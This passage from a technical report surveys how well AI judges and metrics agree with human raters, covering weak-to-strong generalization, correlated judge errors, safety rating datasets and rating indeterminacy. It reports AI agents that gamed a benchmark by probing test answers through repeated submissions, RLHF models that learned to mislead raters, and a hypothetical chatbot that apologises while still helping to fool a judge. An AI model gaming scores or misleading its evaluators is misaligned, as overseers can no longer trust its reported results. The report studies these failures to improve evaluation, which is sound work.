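The classroom study has such an outcome, the teacher's *value-added* score, which measures how much more or less the students improved on tests than their earlier results and backgrounds would predict. The score is noisy and covers a whole year, so a rating of a few minutes of teaching can't predict it well.

Hardy (2025), in *Measuring Teaching with LLMs*, trained similar encoders and compared them with value-added scores. Encoders that agreed more with the experts had combined scores that were more closely related to student learning, though the analysis inflated this relationship by choosing the combination of items that best fitted the outcome. On single items, more training sometimes increased an encoder's agreement with the experts but weakened its relationship with student learning, perhaps because the encoder had begun to fit the noise in the experts'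 ratings.

Prompted language models did worse. Wang and Demszky's 2023 results are weak evidence about newer models, but Hardy and Kim (*Knowledge without Wisdom*, 2026) tested 16 models, including DeepSeek-R1, on the same kind of transcript. The models' ratings agreed with each other much more than with the experts' ratings. The experts' ratings correlated weakly but positively with value-added scores, between 0.02 and 0.12 on the four items tested, while the models' correlations were often negative.

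Combining the models made this worse. For the handling of student errors, the typical correlation with value-added scores went from about −0.15 for single models to −0.28 for weighted averages of several models. Attenuation would explain the change. If the models share a tendency to give higher ratings where students learn less, random errors weaken that correlation in a single model's ratings, and averaging reduces those errors. Perhaps the models gave high scores to transcripts with many corrections, which can also come from a class that isn't following the lesson.

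Hardy and Kim acknowledge that the choice of test lessons may have introduced confounding factors, so the negative correlations may not hold for other classrooms. These correlations are still a good reason not to treat agreement among several language models as evidence that the models are right.

### A stable but irrelevant cue

Another item, on whether the class develops general rules from several examples, shows how a model can be more consistent than experts for the wrong reason. The experts could hardly rate it. Their ratings correlated with each other at only 0.19, and their consistency across a teacher's lessons was 0.03. The encoders' ratings correlated with the experts' at 0.33, and their consistency was 0.08. If the encoders' errors had been independent of the experts', the correlations of 0.19 and 0.33 would imply that the encoders had a validity of 0.76.

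But Hardy found that all five encoders relied on some irrelevant feature of the language and were biased against Black teachers. Fewer than 1% of the training labels on this item had the top score, so the encoders had very few examples of good teaching to learn from, and the teachers in those examples may have spoken in similar ways.

A teacher's way of speaking changes little from lesson to lesson, so a model that responds to it will score the teacher consistently. A program that scored teachers by how often they said "okay" would probably be more consistent than any of the experts. A generalizability analysis would correctly attribute much of the variance in its scores to the teacher, even though the scores would not measure the quality of the teaching. Hardy's calculation for human observers has the same weakness, because it counts any consistent difference between teachers as signal.

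The cue could also have raised the encoders' agreement with the experts on new lessons, because some of the experts may have reacted to the same way of speaking. Hardy also seems to have held out lessons rather than teachers, so the encoders may have recognised the speech of teachers whose other lessons they had trained on. Testing them on new teachers would rule out that explanation. To test for the cue itself, researchers could reword a transcript in another dialect without changing the mathematics and check whether the score changes.

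## Labels made by another model: when a student surpasses its supervisor

The encoders that rated teachers learned from human experts, but developers can also train a model on labels from another model, even a less capable one, and the trained model can be more accurate than its labels. Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023) tested this at OpenAI in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*. They expected people would one day have to supervise AI systems whose work they couldn't fully judge, such as a million lines of complicated code. Since those systems didn't exist yet, they used small language models in place of the people and large ones in place of the systems.

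### The experiment and its score

Burns and colleagues first trained a small model, the *weak supervisor*, on true answers and had it label new examples. They then trained a much larger model, the *student*, on those labels. They also trained another copy of the large model on true answers to estimate the best it could do, which they called the ceiling. They tested all three models against true answers none of them had seen.

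They summarised each result as the *performance gap recovered* (PGR):

PGR = (student − supervisor) / (ceiling − supervisor)

A PGR of 0 means the student is no more accurate than its supervisor, and a PGR of 1 means the student is as accurate as if it had learned from true answers.

In one of their smaller experiments, the supervisor was AlexNet, a 2012 image classifier that named the object correctly in 56.6% of images. The student was a simple classifier built on a newer vision model that had learned from images without any labels. After training on AlexNet's labels for 40,000 images, the student was right 64.2% of the time. When trained on correct labels instead, it reached 74.9%. The PGR is therefore (64.2 − 56.6) / (74.9 − 56.6) = 7.6 / 18.3 = 41.5%.

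A higher PGR doesn't always mean a better student. A student built on a different vision model had a PGR of 57.8% but was right only 60.7% of the time, because its ceiling was 63.7%.

### Good results on language, poor ones on reward modelling

The main experiments used models from the GPT-4 family. The largest was trained with about ten million times as much computation as the smallest. The table shows how much of the gap the students recovered after ordinary training on weak labels, and what helped most.

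| Task | PGR with ordinary training | What helped |
|---|---|---|
| 22 language datasets, on subjects such as ethics and common sense | Above 20% even with very weak supervisors, and often above 50% for the largest students | Letting the student trust its own confident answers, which raised the median from about 25% to nearly 80% for the widest gap in size |
| Chess puzzles | Near 0 with the smallest supervisors, but sometimes above 40% when the models were close in size | Passing the labels through a chain of increasingly large models |
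| Reward modelling | About 10%, and almost never above 20% | First training the student to generate the conversations, which added roughly 10 to 20 points |

A *reward model* predicts which of two chatbot answers people would prefer, and developers then train the chatbot to get high scores from it. A reward model is effectively an evaluation metric, so the poor result on this task matters most for this report. If a supervisor were right 60% of the time and the ceiling were 75%, a PGR of 10% would bring the student to only 61.5%.

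Burns and colleagues don't know why the language tasks went so much better. They acknowledge that the models' *pretraining*, the initial training on large amounts of text, probably included similar questions. The largest models could solve many of the language tasks when given five examples. The pretraining text probably included much less about which chatbot answers OpenAI's raters would prefer.

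The "true answers" in reward modelling are also human preferences, which contain mistakes. Random mistakes in the test labels can't explain the low PGR. If a fifth of the test labels are wrong at random, a model with accuracy *a* has a measured accuracy of 0.2 + 0.6*a*. This shrinks both differences in the PGR formula by the same factor, which cancels. Mistakes that the raters share could matter more. If raters favoured long answers for no good reason, the supervisor and the ceiling model could have learned this bias, since both were trained directly on human preferences, and a student that avoided it would score lower.

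### Which mistakes the student copies

In the simulation by Richie and colleagues, the model was more accurate than its raters because their random errors averaged out. A supervising model, however, normally gives the same label whenever it sees the same input, so a student with enough data could learn all of the supervisor's mistakes. Burns and colleagues note that with unlimited data, ordinary training should make the student imitate its supervisor perfectly, for a PGR of 0. The student surpasses its supervisor only because it learns some patterns sooner than others.

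They propose that a pretrained student already represents the concept behind the labels, such as whether a review is positive, so a few labels are enough to show it which concept to use. The supervisor's mistakes are harder to learn if they don't follow a pattern the student can easily represent.

They tested this with a set of science questions. In one version, the supervisor used only some of the features available to the student, so the student could reproduce the supervisor's mistakes exactly, and the student was hardly more accurate than the supervisor. In another version, they took the true answers and flipped some at random until the labels were as inaccurate as the supervisor's. The student became much more accurate than these labels. When they added random flips to a supervisor's own labels, the student removed the random mistakes but kept the systematic ones, so it ended up about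 as accurate as the supervisor had been before the flips.

They also made copying as easy as possible by putting the supervisor's label in the prompt, and the average PGR on the language tasks fell from about 20% to 0.2%.

The students in the main experiments copied some of their supervisors' mistakes too. A perfect student would agree with its supervisor only as often as the supervisor is right, but these students often agreed noticeably more. In reward modelling with a large size gap between student and supervisor, the student's accuracy often rose and then fell before it had gone through the labels once. Stopping training when accuracy peaked would have helped, but finding that point requires true answers.

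The method that worked best on language tasks trains the student partly on the supervisor's labels and partly on the student's own predictions, so that the student can keep its answer when the supervisor disagrees. Students trained this way copied fewer of the supervisor's mistakes. Presumably they also keep more of their own confident mistakes, so the method depends on the student being right more often than the supervisor when they disagree.

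Larger students copied fewer of the supervisor's mistakes than smaller ones did. Burns and colleagues warn that this may not hold when people provide the labels. Language models trained on human writing become very good at predicting what people will say, so a capable student may easily learn human mistakes.

In *On the Blessing of Pre-training in Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, Yao, Wang and colleagues (2026) studied a simplified setting where the right answer depends on a single direction in the data. They proved that training on weak labels makes the student more accurate than its supervisor if pretraining has already brought the student close enough to that direction. Earlier proofs had shown that learning can fail from a random starting point. The pretrained student improves at first and then stops at a limit set by the supervisor's bias, much as a metric fitted to human labels stops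 at the accuracy of the raters' consensus.

### What later work changed

Burns and colleagues described the supervisor as drawing out what the student already knew. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025) found evidence that the supervisor also adds knowledge. Goel, Strüber and colleagues trained 12 pairs of open models on 15 of the language tasks that Burns and colleagues had used. The student gained more on tasks where the two models had made different mistakes before training. The correlation between the similarity of their mistakes and the student's gain was −0.85, or −0.35 after controlling for the difference in accuracy between the two models.

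On average, the supervisors were right 79.2% of the time, the students trained on their labels 82.5%, and the students trained on true answers 86.3%. The students trained on the supervisors' labels therefore recovered about 46% of the performance gap (PGR). Goel and colleagues argue that the real ceiling is 89.2%, the share of questions that either the supervisor or the student trained on true answers gets right. Reaching that ceiling would require knowing which of the two to believe when they disagree. When the student trained on true answers was wrong, the supervisor was right only about a fifth of the time.

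Another way to improve the student is to remove bad labels before training. Burns and colleagues tried keeping only the labels the supervisor was most confident about, but this helped only when the labels were very bad. *Trust Functions* (2026) instead trained a network to predict from the supervisor's internal activity whether each label was right. In general knowledge, mathematics and chess, students trained on the labels that passed this filter did about as well as students trained on true answers. The network must presumably learn from some labels already known to be right or wrong, so the method still needs some true answers, though fewer.

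The most striking progress was on chat preferences, which are used in reward modelling. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues spent seven days tuning earlier methods on a pair of small open models and reached a PGR of 23%. They then gave the problem to nine AI agents based on Claude Opus 4.6, which worked in parallel for five days and reached 97%. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) reports that the agents' best method also recovered 94% of the gap on mathematics and 47% on code, while their second-best recovered 75% on mathematics but made results worse on code.

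The 97% probably overestimates how well the method would do on new chat data. The agents could submit predictions as often as they liked and see the resulting PGR, so they were partly fitting their methods to the test answers. Some tried many random seeds and kept the best, and some worked out individual test answers by changing one prediction at a time and watching the score. Anthropic disqualified the cheating it detected, and the results on mathematics and code show that at least one method's gains didn't come only from fitting the test answers. But the agents found that method using constant feedback based on the true answers, which someone supervising a superhuman model wouldn't have.

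One of the agents' methods, with a PGR of 78%, estimates how likely each weak label is to be wrong from signals such as the supervisor's confidence and whether the student's initial judgment agrees. It then combines the label with that judgment. Wen and colleagues also tried the method on Claude Sonnet 4, a much larger model, where it added only 0.5 points, which could be chance. They found that the model's initial judgments were too weak to correct the labels. This fits the theory that the student needs a good starting point, though they suspect that a better way of getting preferences from the model would have helped.

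### When the criterion is another model

In all these experiments, true answers showed whether the student had improved on its labels or copied their mistakes. A developer who validates a judge against model-graded labels doesn't have true answers. If the judge and the labelling model make the same mistakes, the validation counts those mistakes as correct judgments.

Language models share many mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared models' answers to multiple-choice questions from two public leaderboards. On one, with 71 models, two models that were both wrong chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked wrong answers at random. On the other, with 349 models and more options per question, they agreed 42% of the time, compared with 13% at random. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?*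 (2026), the models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time on average.

Random choice is a weak baseline for shared mistakes, because some wrong answers are more tempting than others, and people choose them too. For validation, though, the cause hardly matters, since a shared mistake raises agreement whether it comes from similar training or from a tempting answer.

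Suppose a judge gets 80 of 100 questions right and marks other models by comparing their answers with its own. A weaker model gets 60 right, all among the judge's 80. On the 20 questions the judge gets wrong, the weaker model is wrong too, and it gives the same answer as the judge on 12 of them. The judge therefore marks 72 of the weaker model's answers correct, 12 too many. A better model gets 90 right, including all of the judge's 80. The judge rejects its 10 extra correct answers and accepts 6 of its 10 mistakes, for a score of 86.

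Kim and colleagues found this pattern in real judges, which overrated models less accurate than themselves and underrated more accurate ones. Some judges gave especially inflated scores to models from the same company. A judge's error depends on which model it is grading, so a single correction per judge is not enough. The researchers recommend checking the error rate of each combination of judge and model against true answers.

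### Why judges favour some models

Goel and colleagues found a similar bias when judges graded free-text answers without a reference answer. Nine judges graded 39 models on questions from a hard general-knowledge benchmark. A Qwen judge with 72 billion parameters marked 71% of a small Qwen model's answers correct and 67% of a large Llama model's. On multiple-choice versions of the questions, the small Qwen model got 41% right and the Llama model got 51%.

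Judges gave higher scores to any model whose mistakes resembled theirs, including models from other families. Accurate models also tend to resemble good judges, so the researchers controlled for accuracy. They still found a correlation between similarity and score of 0.35 to 0.65, depending on the judge.

Researchers have often studied a narrower bias called *self-preference*, a judge's tendency to favour its own outputs. It is hard to measure because those outputs may actually be better, and *Who Judges Matters* (2026) cites earlier work showing that simple comparisons can confuse bias with quality. Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges*, avoided much of this problem by using a task with no right answers. When the judges didn't know who had made a selection, they no longer favoured their own. Labelling a selection as the judge's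 own raised its score, and labelling it as someone else's lowered it, regardless of who had made it.

Developers should therefore hide each output's author from the judge. This won't remove the bias that Goel and colleagues found, because a judge that has learned a false claim can accept it from any author.

### Panels of judges

Some developers average or poll several judges from different companies, hoping that their errors will cancel. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, tested a panel of nine models from seven families on whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. For each of 1,000 questions, the majority of 100 people's answers served as the truth. The judges' errors had an average correlation of 0.391. A formula closely related to Spearman–Brown then gives the number of independent votes that the panel is worth:

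9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391) = 2.2

With the same average correlation, even an unlimited number of judges would be worth only 1 / 0.391 = 2.6 votes. The panel's majority was right 72.0% of the time, compared with 71.8% for the best single judge. On two other datasets, the best judge beat the panel by 6.5 and 2.5 points, although Kohli could identify the best judge only by using human labels. All nine judges agreed on 319 questions and were wrong on about 9% of them. Independent judges of this accuracy would almost never all agree on a wrong answer.

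Mistakes in the human labels could make these correlations look larger than they are. If the human majority is wrong and nine accurate judges are right, all nine seem to make the same mistake. For example, Kim and colleagues subtracted a human rating of each résumé from each of 20 models' ratings, and these differences correlated at about 0.65 between models. If each model's error were as large as the human's and none of the errors were related, the differences would still correlate at 0.5, because they all contain the same human error.

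However, label mistakes are unlikely to explain all of the correlation. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, found correlations of about 0.3 on a set of simple factual statements with almost no labelling mistakes.

### Does a different family help?

Gorbett and colleagues tested how much independence a developer gains by pairing models from different families. They studied 15 open models from five families and measured how often two models both accepted the same false statement. For two models with error rates p₁ and p₂ and an error correlation of ρ, this rate is:

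both wrong = p₁ × p₂ + ρ × √(p₁(1 − p₁)) × √(p₂(1 − p₂))

The first term is the overlap expected by chance, and the second is the extra overlap from shared error. The researchers mostly read each model's verdict from its internal activity, using a simple classifier called a probe. With one type of probe, errors correlated at 0.36 between models from the same family and 0.26 between models from different families. But the rate at which both models accepted a false statement was only slightly lower across families, at 8.9% compared with 9.8% within them. With another type of probe, that rate was higher across families, at 8.9% compared with 8.4%.

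Two of the families contained only one model each, and both were less accurate than average, which made the pairs from different families look worse. When Gorbett and colleagues left these models out, the benefit of pairing models from different families was still no more than about one percentage point. Individual pairs ranged from 0.5% to 29%, so choosing an accurate second model mattered much more than choosing one from another family.

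The table shows the effect on validation when a judge and a labelling model each answer 80% of yes/no questions correctly. It uses the two correlations from the first type of probe. Gorbett and colleagues measured these only on false statements, so the table's figures are rough illustrations.

| Judge being validated | Both wrong | Agreement with the labels |
|---|---|---|
| 80% accurate, independent errors | 4.0% | 68.0% |
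| 80% accurate, different family from the labelling model | 8.2% | 76.3% |
| 80% accurate, same family as the labelling model | 9.8% | 79.5% |
| Perfect | 0% | 80.0% |

A judge that is wrong a fifth of the time would look almost perfect when checked against a model from its own family. Using a model from another family removes less than a third of this overestimate of its accuracy. So although SciIntBench's two judges came from different companies, their close agreement on Covert requests is weak evidence that they were right where the human majority disagreed with them.

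The problem of shared errors may also be getting worse. Goel and colleagues compared 130 models and found that more capable ones made more similar mistakes, even when they came from different developers. Kim and colleagues found the same trend. Newer models have since overtaken the ones in both studies, so the current level of shared error could be different.

Developers can detect some shared mistakes without any labels. Gorbett and colleagues gave models pairs of statements of which exactly one was true, such as "Sixty-one is smaller than seventy-two" and the same sentence with "larger". A model that accepts both statements must be wrong about one of them, so two models that each accept both have made the same mistake. On three of the datasets, typically 8% to 37% of the statements that two models both accepted in their text outputs were false, and this check could prove that at least 2%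 to 11% were. Two judges could pass the check perfectly and still share mistakes, because if both accept the false statement and reject the true one, their answers are consistent and the check misses the error.

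## Safety ratings of chatbot conversations

Whether a chatbot's reply is safe is often a matter of opinion. *Annotation alignment* (Movva, Koh and Pierson, 2024) tested five language models as safety judges on 350 conversations, each rated by 112 people. The best judge, GPT-4, matched the average rating more closely than most individual raters did.

### GPT-4 and the 112 raters

The conversations come from DICES, a public dataset in which crowd workers talked to the chatbot LaMDA about sensitive topics and other crowd workers rated its last reply in each conversation. The raters answered whether the reply was harmful, unfairly biased, misinformed, politically partisan or polarising. Movva and colleagues counted a rating as "unsafe" if the rater said yes to any of these five questions, so the average rating is the share of raters who found the reply unsafe. The judges got similar instructions,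 wrote a one-sentence analysis and gave a score from 1 to 5.

GPT-4's scores correlated with the average rating at 0.61. The median rater's verdicts correlated with it at 0.51, and the middle half of the raters fell between 0.44 and 0.58. A five-point score carries more information than a yes/no verdict, so converting GPT-4's scores to yes/no makes the comparison fairer. The correlation is then 0.59, higher than for about 81% of the raters. However, GPT-4 with this prompt was the best of ten combinations of model and prompt, and only three beat the median rater on yes/no verdicts. Without the written analysis, GPT-4 reached only 0.47.

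Movva and colleagues don't say whether they left each rater out of the average when they calculated that rater's correlation with it. Including the rater would raise the human correlations, because the average would include the rater's own verdict. With 112 raters, the formulas of classical test theory imply that leaving each rater out would lower the median only from 0.51 to about 0.50. The researchers had also dropped 11 of the original 123 raters for disagreeing with the majority more than 80% of the time, which probably raised the median a little too.

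So GPT-4 predicted the pool's opinion better than a typical rater did, but this doesn't mean that it judged safety better than the pool. The average of three random raters correlated with the full average at 0.72, well above GPT-4's correlation, and the averages of two random halves of the pool correlated at 0.95. By the Spearman–Brown formula, GPT-4 predicted the full average about as well as slightly fewer than two raters would. No judge can beat the pool if "safe" means whatever the pool thinks on average, and the study has no data on other meanings, such as whether the user later came to harm.

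The average of so many people contains very little random error, so noise in the labels can't explain why GPT-4 reached only 0.61. The disagreements followed a pattern. GPT-4 rated as safe 27 replies that most people had called unsafe, and in 17 of these LaMDA had given advice that looked harmless. For example, a user who was cheating on their wife asked what to do, and LaMDA recommended "open and honest communication". About 77% of the raters called this reply unsafe, but GPT-4 rated it completely safe.

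Conversely, GPT-4 rated 21 replies unsafe that most people had called safe. In 15 of them, LaMDA had used a stereotype, often a flattering one, or had not objected to a hateful remark. When a user asked for an adjective to describe Asian women, LaMDA's answers included "hard-working" and "elegant". GPT-4 rated the reply unsafe, but only 26% of the raters did. Another hundred raters from the same pool would probably have voted the same way. The raters' instructions may also explain some of the gap. They may have discouraged advice, but the DICES team didn't publish them in full.

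### Later judges

The version of GPT-4 in that study dates from January 2024, and much stronger models have since replaced it. *Chain of Risk* (2026) compared two newer judges, Claude 4.5 Haiku and Gemini Flash 3, with three people on 80 samples of models' reasoning and final answers. On final answers, the judges' ratings correlated with the people's at 0.82, and the people's ratings correlated with each other at 0.78. On reasoning, the figures were 0.80 and 0.74. If the judges' errors were independent of the people's, the judges were slightly more accurate than one person. But with only 80 samples, differences this small could be due to chance.

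Other judges have done much worse, especially on health topics. *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* (2026) reviewed 13 studies in which the correlation between judges and experts ranged from 0.40 to 0.94, with a median of 0.69. GPT-4o reached only 0.48 when rating counselling replies on subjective aspects of safety. In *Building Benchmarks from the Ground Up* (2025), a study of health chatbots, two judges gave nearly every answer a high score. Their scores had a correlation of about 0.40 with each other but only about 0.13 with the human ratings.

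A judge can improve if it gets outside information. *AnswerCarefully* (2025) asked an older version of GPT-4 to rate Japanese answers to sensitive questions. The judge's correlation with the average rating of three people rose from 0.45–0.55 to 0.57–0.68 when it could also read reference answers. The fair standard is a fourth person, who would correlate with the average of three at about 0.73 if people correlate with each other at 0.63. The judge seems to fall short of that, although its correlation was close to the 0.56–0.70 found between pairs of people.

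The choice of raters can matter more than the choice of judge. *Agreement With Humans Is Not a Property of the Judge* (Narayanan, 2026) compared one judge's scores for 1,600 text summaries with two panels' ratings of them. The scores correlated with three experts' ratings at 0.43 to 0.61, but with five crowd workers' ratings at 0.03 to 0.07. Both panels' averages were reliable, so correcting for random error would not have removed the difference. The experts were no better than the judge at predicting the crowd's ratings. The two panels apparently had different ideas of a good summary, and a developer can't tell from agreement figures which idea to prefer.

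### Raters who could accept either answer

Raters can also give one label when they would have accepted the opposite one. Suppose a comment would be an insult between strangers but a joke between friends, and the rater doesn't know which the people were. In *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy*, Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues (2025) use the term *rating indeterminacy* for cases where a rater considers more than one answer correct, because the context is missing or the definition of a word like "toxic" is vague.

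Most labelling tasks use *forced choice*, in which a rater must pick one answer. The alternative is a *response set*, in which the rater ticks every answer that could reasonably apply. Suppose that of 100 people rating a comment, 30 find only "toxic" reasonable, 40 find only "not toxic" reasonable, and 30 find both reasonable. If the last 30 split evenly under forced choice, 45 people answer "toxic" and 55 answer "not toxic".

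The same 45–55 result could come from 100 people who all had firm opinions. A website that removes any comment most people could reasonably call toxic should remove the comment in the first case, where 60 people accept "toxic", but keep it in the second, where only 45 do. Guerdan and colleagues prove that nobody can recover the response sets from forced choices alone, unless the task includes a separate option for every combination of acceptable answers.

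Forced choice can also make a good judge appear inaccurate. Suppose that, over repeated runs, a judge finds only "toxic", only "not toxic", or both answers acceptable in the same proportions as the 100 people, but answers "toxic" whenever both are acceptable. It would answer "toxic" in 60% of runs, so its usual verdict would be "toxic", while the human majority's would be "not toxic".

Guerdan and colleagues tested how much this matters on 11 rating tasks with eight commercial models as judges. In the toxicity task, Claude 3.5 Sonnet agreed most with people's forced choices, and Mistral Small came seventh. When the researchers instead used response sets to compare which comments the judges and the people would remove, Mistral Small came first. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's decisions were 30% less consistent with the people's than Mistral Small's were.

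The 30% depends on an assumption about how often people who gave the negative answer would also have accepted the positive one. The existing datasets contained only people's forced choices, so the researchers tried a range of values for this rate. They took the range from the models, which they could ask for both a forced choice and every acceptable answer. The estimated rate varied a lot between models, for example from 0.10 to 0.53 when they rated the fluency of summaries. The rate for human raters might fall outside this range.

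The agreement measure also affected which judge won. Percentage agreement and kappa, which compare single labels, picked poor judges even when few people were undecided. A better choice was *Kullback–Leibler divergence*, which compares the share of people who give each answer with the share of the judge's repeated runs that give it:

divergence = sum over answers of (human share) × log(human share / judge's share)

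The formula heavily penalises a judge that almost never gives an answer that many people give. It worked best among the measures based on forced choices, and its performance dropped little until about 20% to 30% of the people who gave the negative answer would also have accepted the positive one. Swapping the judge and the people in the formula made it less reliable. The best measure overall compared the share of people who would accept each answer with the share of the judge's runs that would accept it.

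The simplest remedy is to add a "maybe" option and tell raters to use it when both answers are reasonable. Where that isn't possible, Guerdan and colleagues recommend collecting response sets. Developers who already have forced choices can collect both kinds of rating for a small sample and use that sample to estimate the remaining response sets. In the experiments, a sample of 100 worked almost as well as complete data.

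### Different uses of the same scale

A finer scale, such as 0 (harmless) to 4 (completely harmful), lets raters give more detail than yes or no, but people may use the numbers differently. *Nuanced Safety in Generative AI* (Mishra, Rastogi and colleagues, 2025) studied ratings of AI-generated images paired with their prompts. Crowd workers of different ages, genders and ethnicities used the 0–4 scale, and five experts with detailed rules marked each item safe or unsafe.

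Mishra and colleagues checked whether experts were more likely to call an item unsafe when a group of raters gave it a higher score. Groups of East Asian and Latinx raters separated safe items from unsafe ones about as well as other groups, but their higher scores matched the experts' verdicts less consistently. As the East Asian raters' most common score for an item rose from 1 to 3, the share of "unsafe" expert verdicts didn't rise consistently. Across all crowd workers, scores matched the experts' verdicts less closely for biased content than for sexual or violent content.

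These raters may have used the middle of the scale loosely, or they may have disagreed with the experts about which violations are severe. The study can't distinguish these explanations because it measures severity by the experts' rules. Either way, anyone who averages the scores assumes that a 3 means the same amount of harm from every rater, and a metric fitted to the averages will learn a mixture of scales.

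In DICES, white men were more likely than other groups to rate a conversation safe, according to an earlier analysis that Movva and colleagues cite, so a pool with more white men would have produced a different average. GPT-4 couldn't predict which of two ethnic groups would find a conversation more unsafe. Movva and colleagues found no clear evidence that GPT-4 agreed with some groups more than others, but the dataset was too small to rule that out. Raters within a group often varied as much in their agreement with GPT-4 as the whole pool did, so balancing a panel by race and gender leaves much of the disagreement unexplained.

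### More conversations or more raters?

A developer who can afford 1,000 ratings could get one rating each for 1,000 conversations, or 20 ratings each for 50. In *Forest vs Tree*, Pandita, Korn and colleagues (2025) studied this choice with a simulator fitted to DICES and other real datasets. The simulator generates simulated human ratings for each item, along with answers from two models. One model answers as the human raters do, and the other mixes in random noise. The researchers then looked for the smallest number of ratings that could identify the better model at the usual 5% significance level. The table gives their results for DICES with a noise weight of 30%.

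| How the models are compared | Ratings needed | Best number of raters per conversation | Conversations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement with the most common human answer | 1,000 | 1 | 1,000 |
| Average gap between the model's and the people's shares for each answer | 500 | 80 | about 6 |
| Number of conversations on which each model has the smaller gap | 1,000 | 20 | 50 |
| Kullback–Leibler divergence | 1,000 | 300 | about 3 |

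Adding raters per conversation helps little if only the most common answer counts. With many answers per conversation, the noisy model's most common answer is usually right too, so the difference between the models disappears. Measures that use the full range of opinion need many raters, because one person's answer gives almost no information about how opinions vary across a population.

*Building better AI benchmarks* (Korn and Welty, 2026), Google's account of this work, concludes that the usual one to five raters per item are often too few and that developers often need more than ten. It adds that about 1,000 ratings in total can be enough if the developer divides them well for the chosen measure.

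The table's exact numbers deserve less trust than its general pattern. The simulator draws all its conversations from one simple distribution, so its results don't account for how poorly six conversations would represent everything people discuss with a chatbot. The best split also depends on the statistic. For the average gap, 80 raters per conversation gave the smallest p-value, but seven gave the narrowest confidence interval. Pandita and colleagues haven't tested their recommendations on newly collected ratings, which they say would cost more than their laboratory could afford. The simulator treats the raters' distribution of answers as the truth, so it can't be used to work out how many ratings are needed to find a mistake that most raters make.

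### Flaws that raters don't see

When most raters would miss a mistake, adding more raters makes the majority vote more likely to miss it too. Suppose a chatbot writes a program with a security hole that 30% of raters would notice. A single rater finds it 30% of the time, a majority of three finds it 22% of the time, and a majority of 11 finds it only 8% of the time.

Training can make these flaws more common. Developers often use reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) to train chatbots to give answers that people rate highly. If raters can't tell a correct answer from a convincing wrong one, the training rewards both. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested whether this happens in practice in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*. They gave people three to ten minutes to decide whether a model's answer to a reading question or programming problem was correct, then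 compared the verdicts with known correct answers.

RLHF made the models better at convincing people but no better at the tasks. The rate at which people accepted wrong answers rose by 24.1% on the reading questions and by 18.3% on the programming problems. The researchers hadn't trained the models to deceive. For the reading questions, they used a reward based on Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote for the better of two chatbot answers. Raters with more time might have caught more mistakes, but large labelling projects can rarely spend an hour on each answer.

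A result like this can make an accurate metric appear to get worse. Suppose half of a model's programs are wrong, and raters accept every correct program and 30% of the wrong ones. A perfect metric, perhaps one that tests each program thoroughly, agrees with the raters 85% of the time. If RLHF then raises the share of wrong programs that raters accept to 50%, agreement falls to 75%, although the metric is still perfect. A judge that accepts the same convincing but wrong programs as the raters would still agree with them at a high rate. Developers should therefore recheck their raters against known answers after each round of training.

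### Apologies and length

AI judges can also be misled by the way an answer is written. Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant (2025) found in *Safer or Luckier?* that safety judges, including large and capable ones, react to surface features such as apologies and extra length. Some also gave inconsistent verdicts when they repeated the same task. Judges that agreed more with people were not necessarily harder to mislead. Choosing a panel of judges with these weaknesses in mind improved the results but didn't solve the problem, as one might expect from models that share many of their errors.

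A judge can agree closely with correct labels without checking whether the chatbot helped with a dangerous request. Suppose a chatbot refuses 50 dangerous requests and helps with 50 others, and it apologises in 45 of the refusals and 5 of the harmful answers. A judge that rates a response as safe whenever it contains an apology would agree with correct labels 90% of the time, with a kappa of 0.80. If a developer then trained the chatbot to score well with this judge, the chatbot could learn to apologise and help anyway, and the judge would rate all of those harmful answers as safe.

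A rewording test like the one in the AutoMetrics study would catch this. The developer gives the judge the same answer with and without the apology and checks whether the verdict changes.

### Which safety properties leave room for a better metric

A metric has the most potential to be more accurate than its raters on questions of fact, such as whether code has a security hole, whether a dose of medicine is dangerous, or whether instructions for making a poison would work. A metric that runs the code or consults reliable medical data could be more accurate than any number of crowd workers. Researchers can test whether it is, because they can establish the correct answers independently of the ratings.

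Other properties depend on people's reactions, such as whether users find a reply offensive. For these, as for how safe a street feels, the correct answer is whatever the relevant population thinks on average. A metric can still be more accurate than a small panel, or a large one drawn from the wrong population, but it can't be more accurate than the average reaction of the whole population the developer cares about.

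Some properties depend on a rule that the developer has to choose, such as whether a chatbot may express political opinions or give advice. Once the rule is written clearly, most cases have a right answer, and a careful metric might apply the rule more accurately than hurried raters. But a metric can't determine which rule is best. If informed people can still reasonably accept both answers under the rule, there is no single correct label, and a metric can only be judged on how accurately it estimates how many people would accept each answer.

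One conversation in DICES can involve several of these questions. A user asked about treating a cough, and LaMDA recommended tea. About 63% of the raters called the reply unsafe, while GPT-4 rated it completely safe. GPT-4 is almost certainly right that tea is harmless for most people with a cough. But the raters may have thought a chatbot shouldn't give health advice at all, which is a question about the rule. The combined label "unsafe" doesn't show whether raters thought the tea was harmful or objected to the health advice, so a developer who wants to know whether a judge is better than its raters should validate the judge on each property separately.

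## Estimating how often a model is unsafe with an imperfect judge

Developers often use a judge to estimate how often a model gives unsafe answers. The judge grades thousands of outputs, people label a few hundred of them, and a formula uses the human labels to correct the judge's total for its mistakes. This works well if the human labels are right. But if the raters missed unsafe outputs that the judge caught, the formula can subtract real failures from the total and make an unsafe model look safe.

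### Correcting the flag rate

Suppose a judge flags 925 of 10,000 outputs as unsafe. It flags 90% of unsafe outputs (its sensitivity) and passes 95% of safe ones (its specificity). If the true failure rate is θ, then:

flag rate = sensitivity × θ + (1 − specificity) × (1 − θ)

Mixed-group validation uses the same equation to find a test's error rates from known base rates. In 1978 Rogan and Gladen solved it for the base rate instead:

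θ = (flag rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

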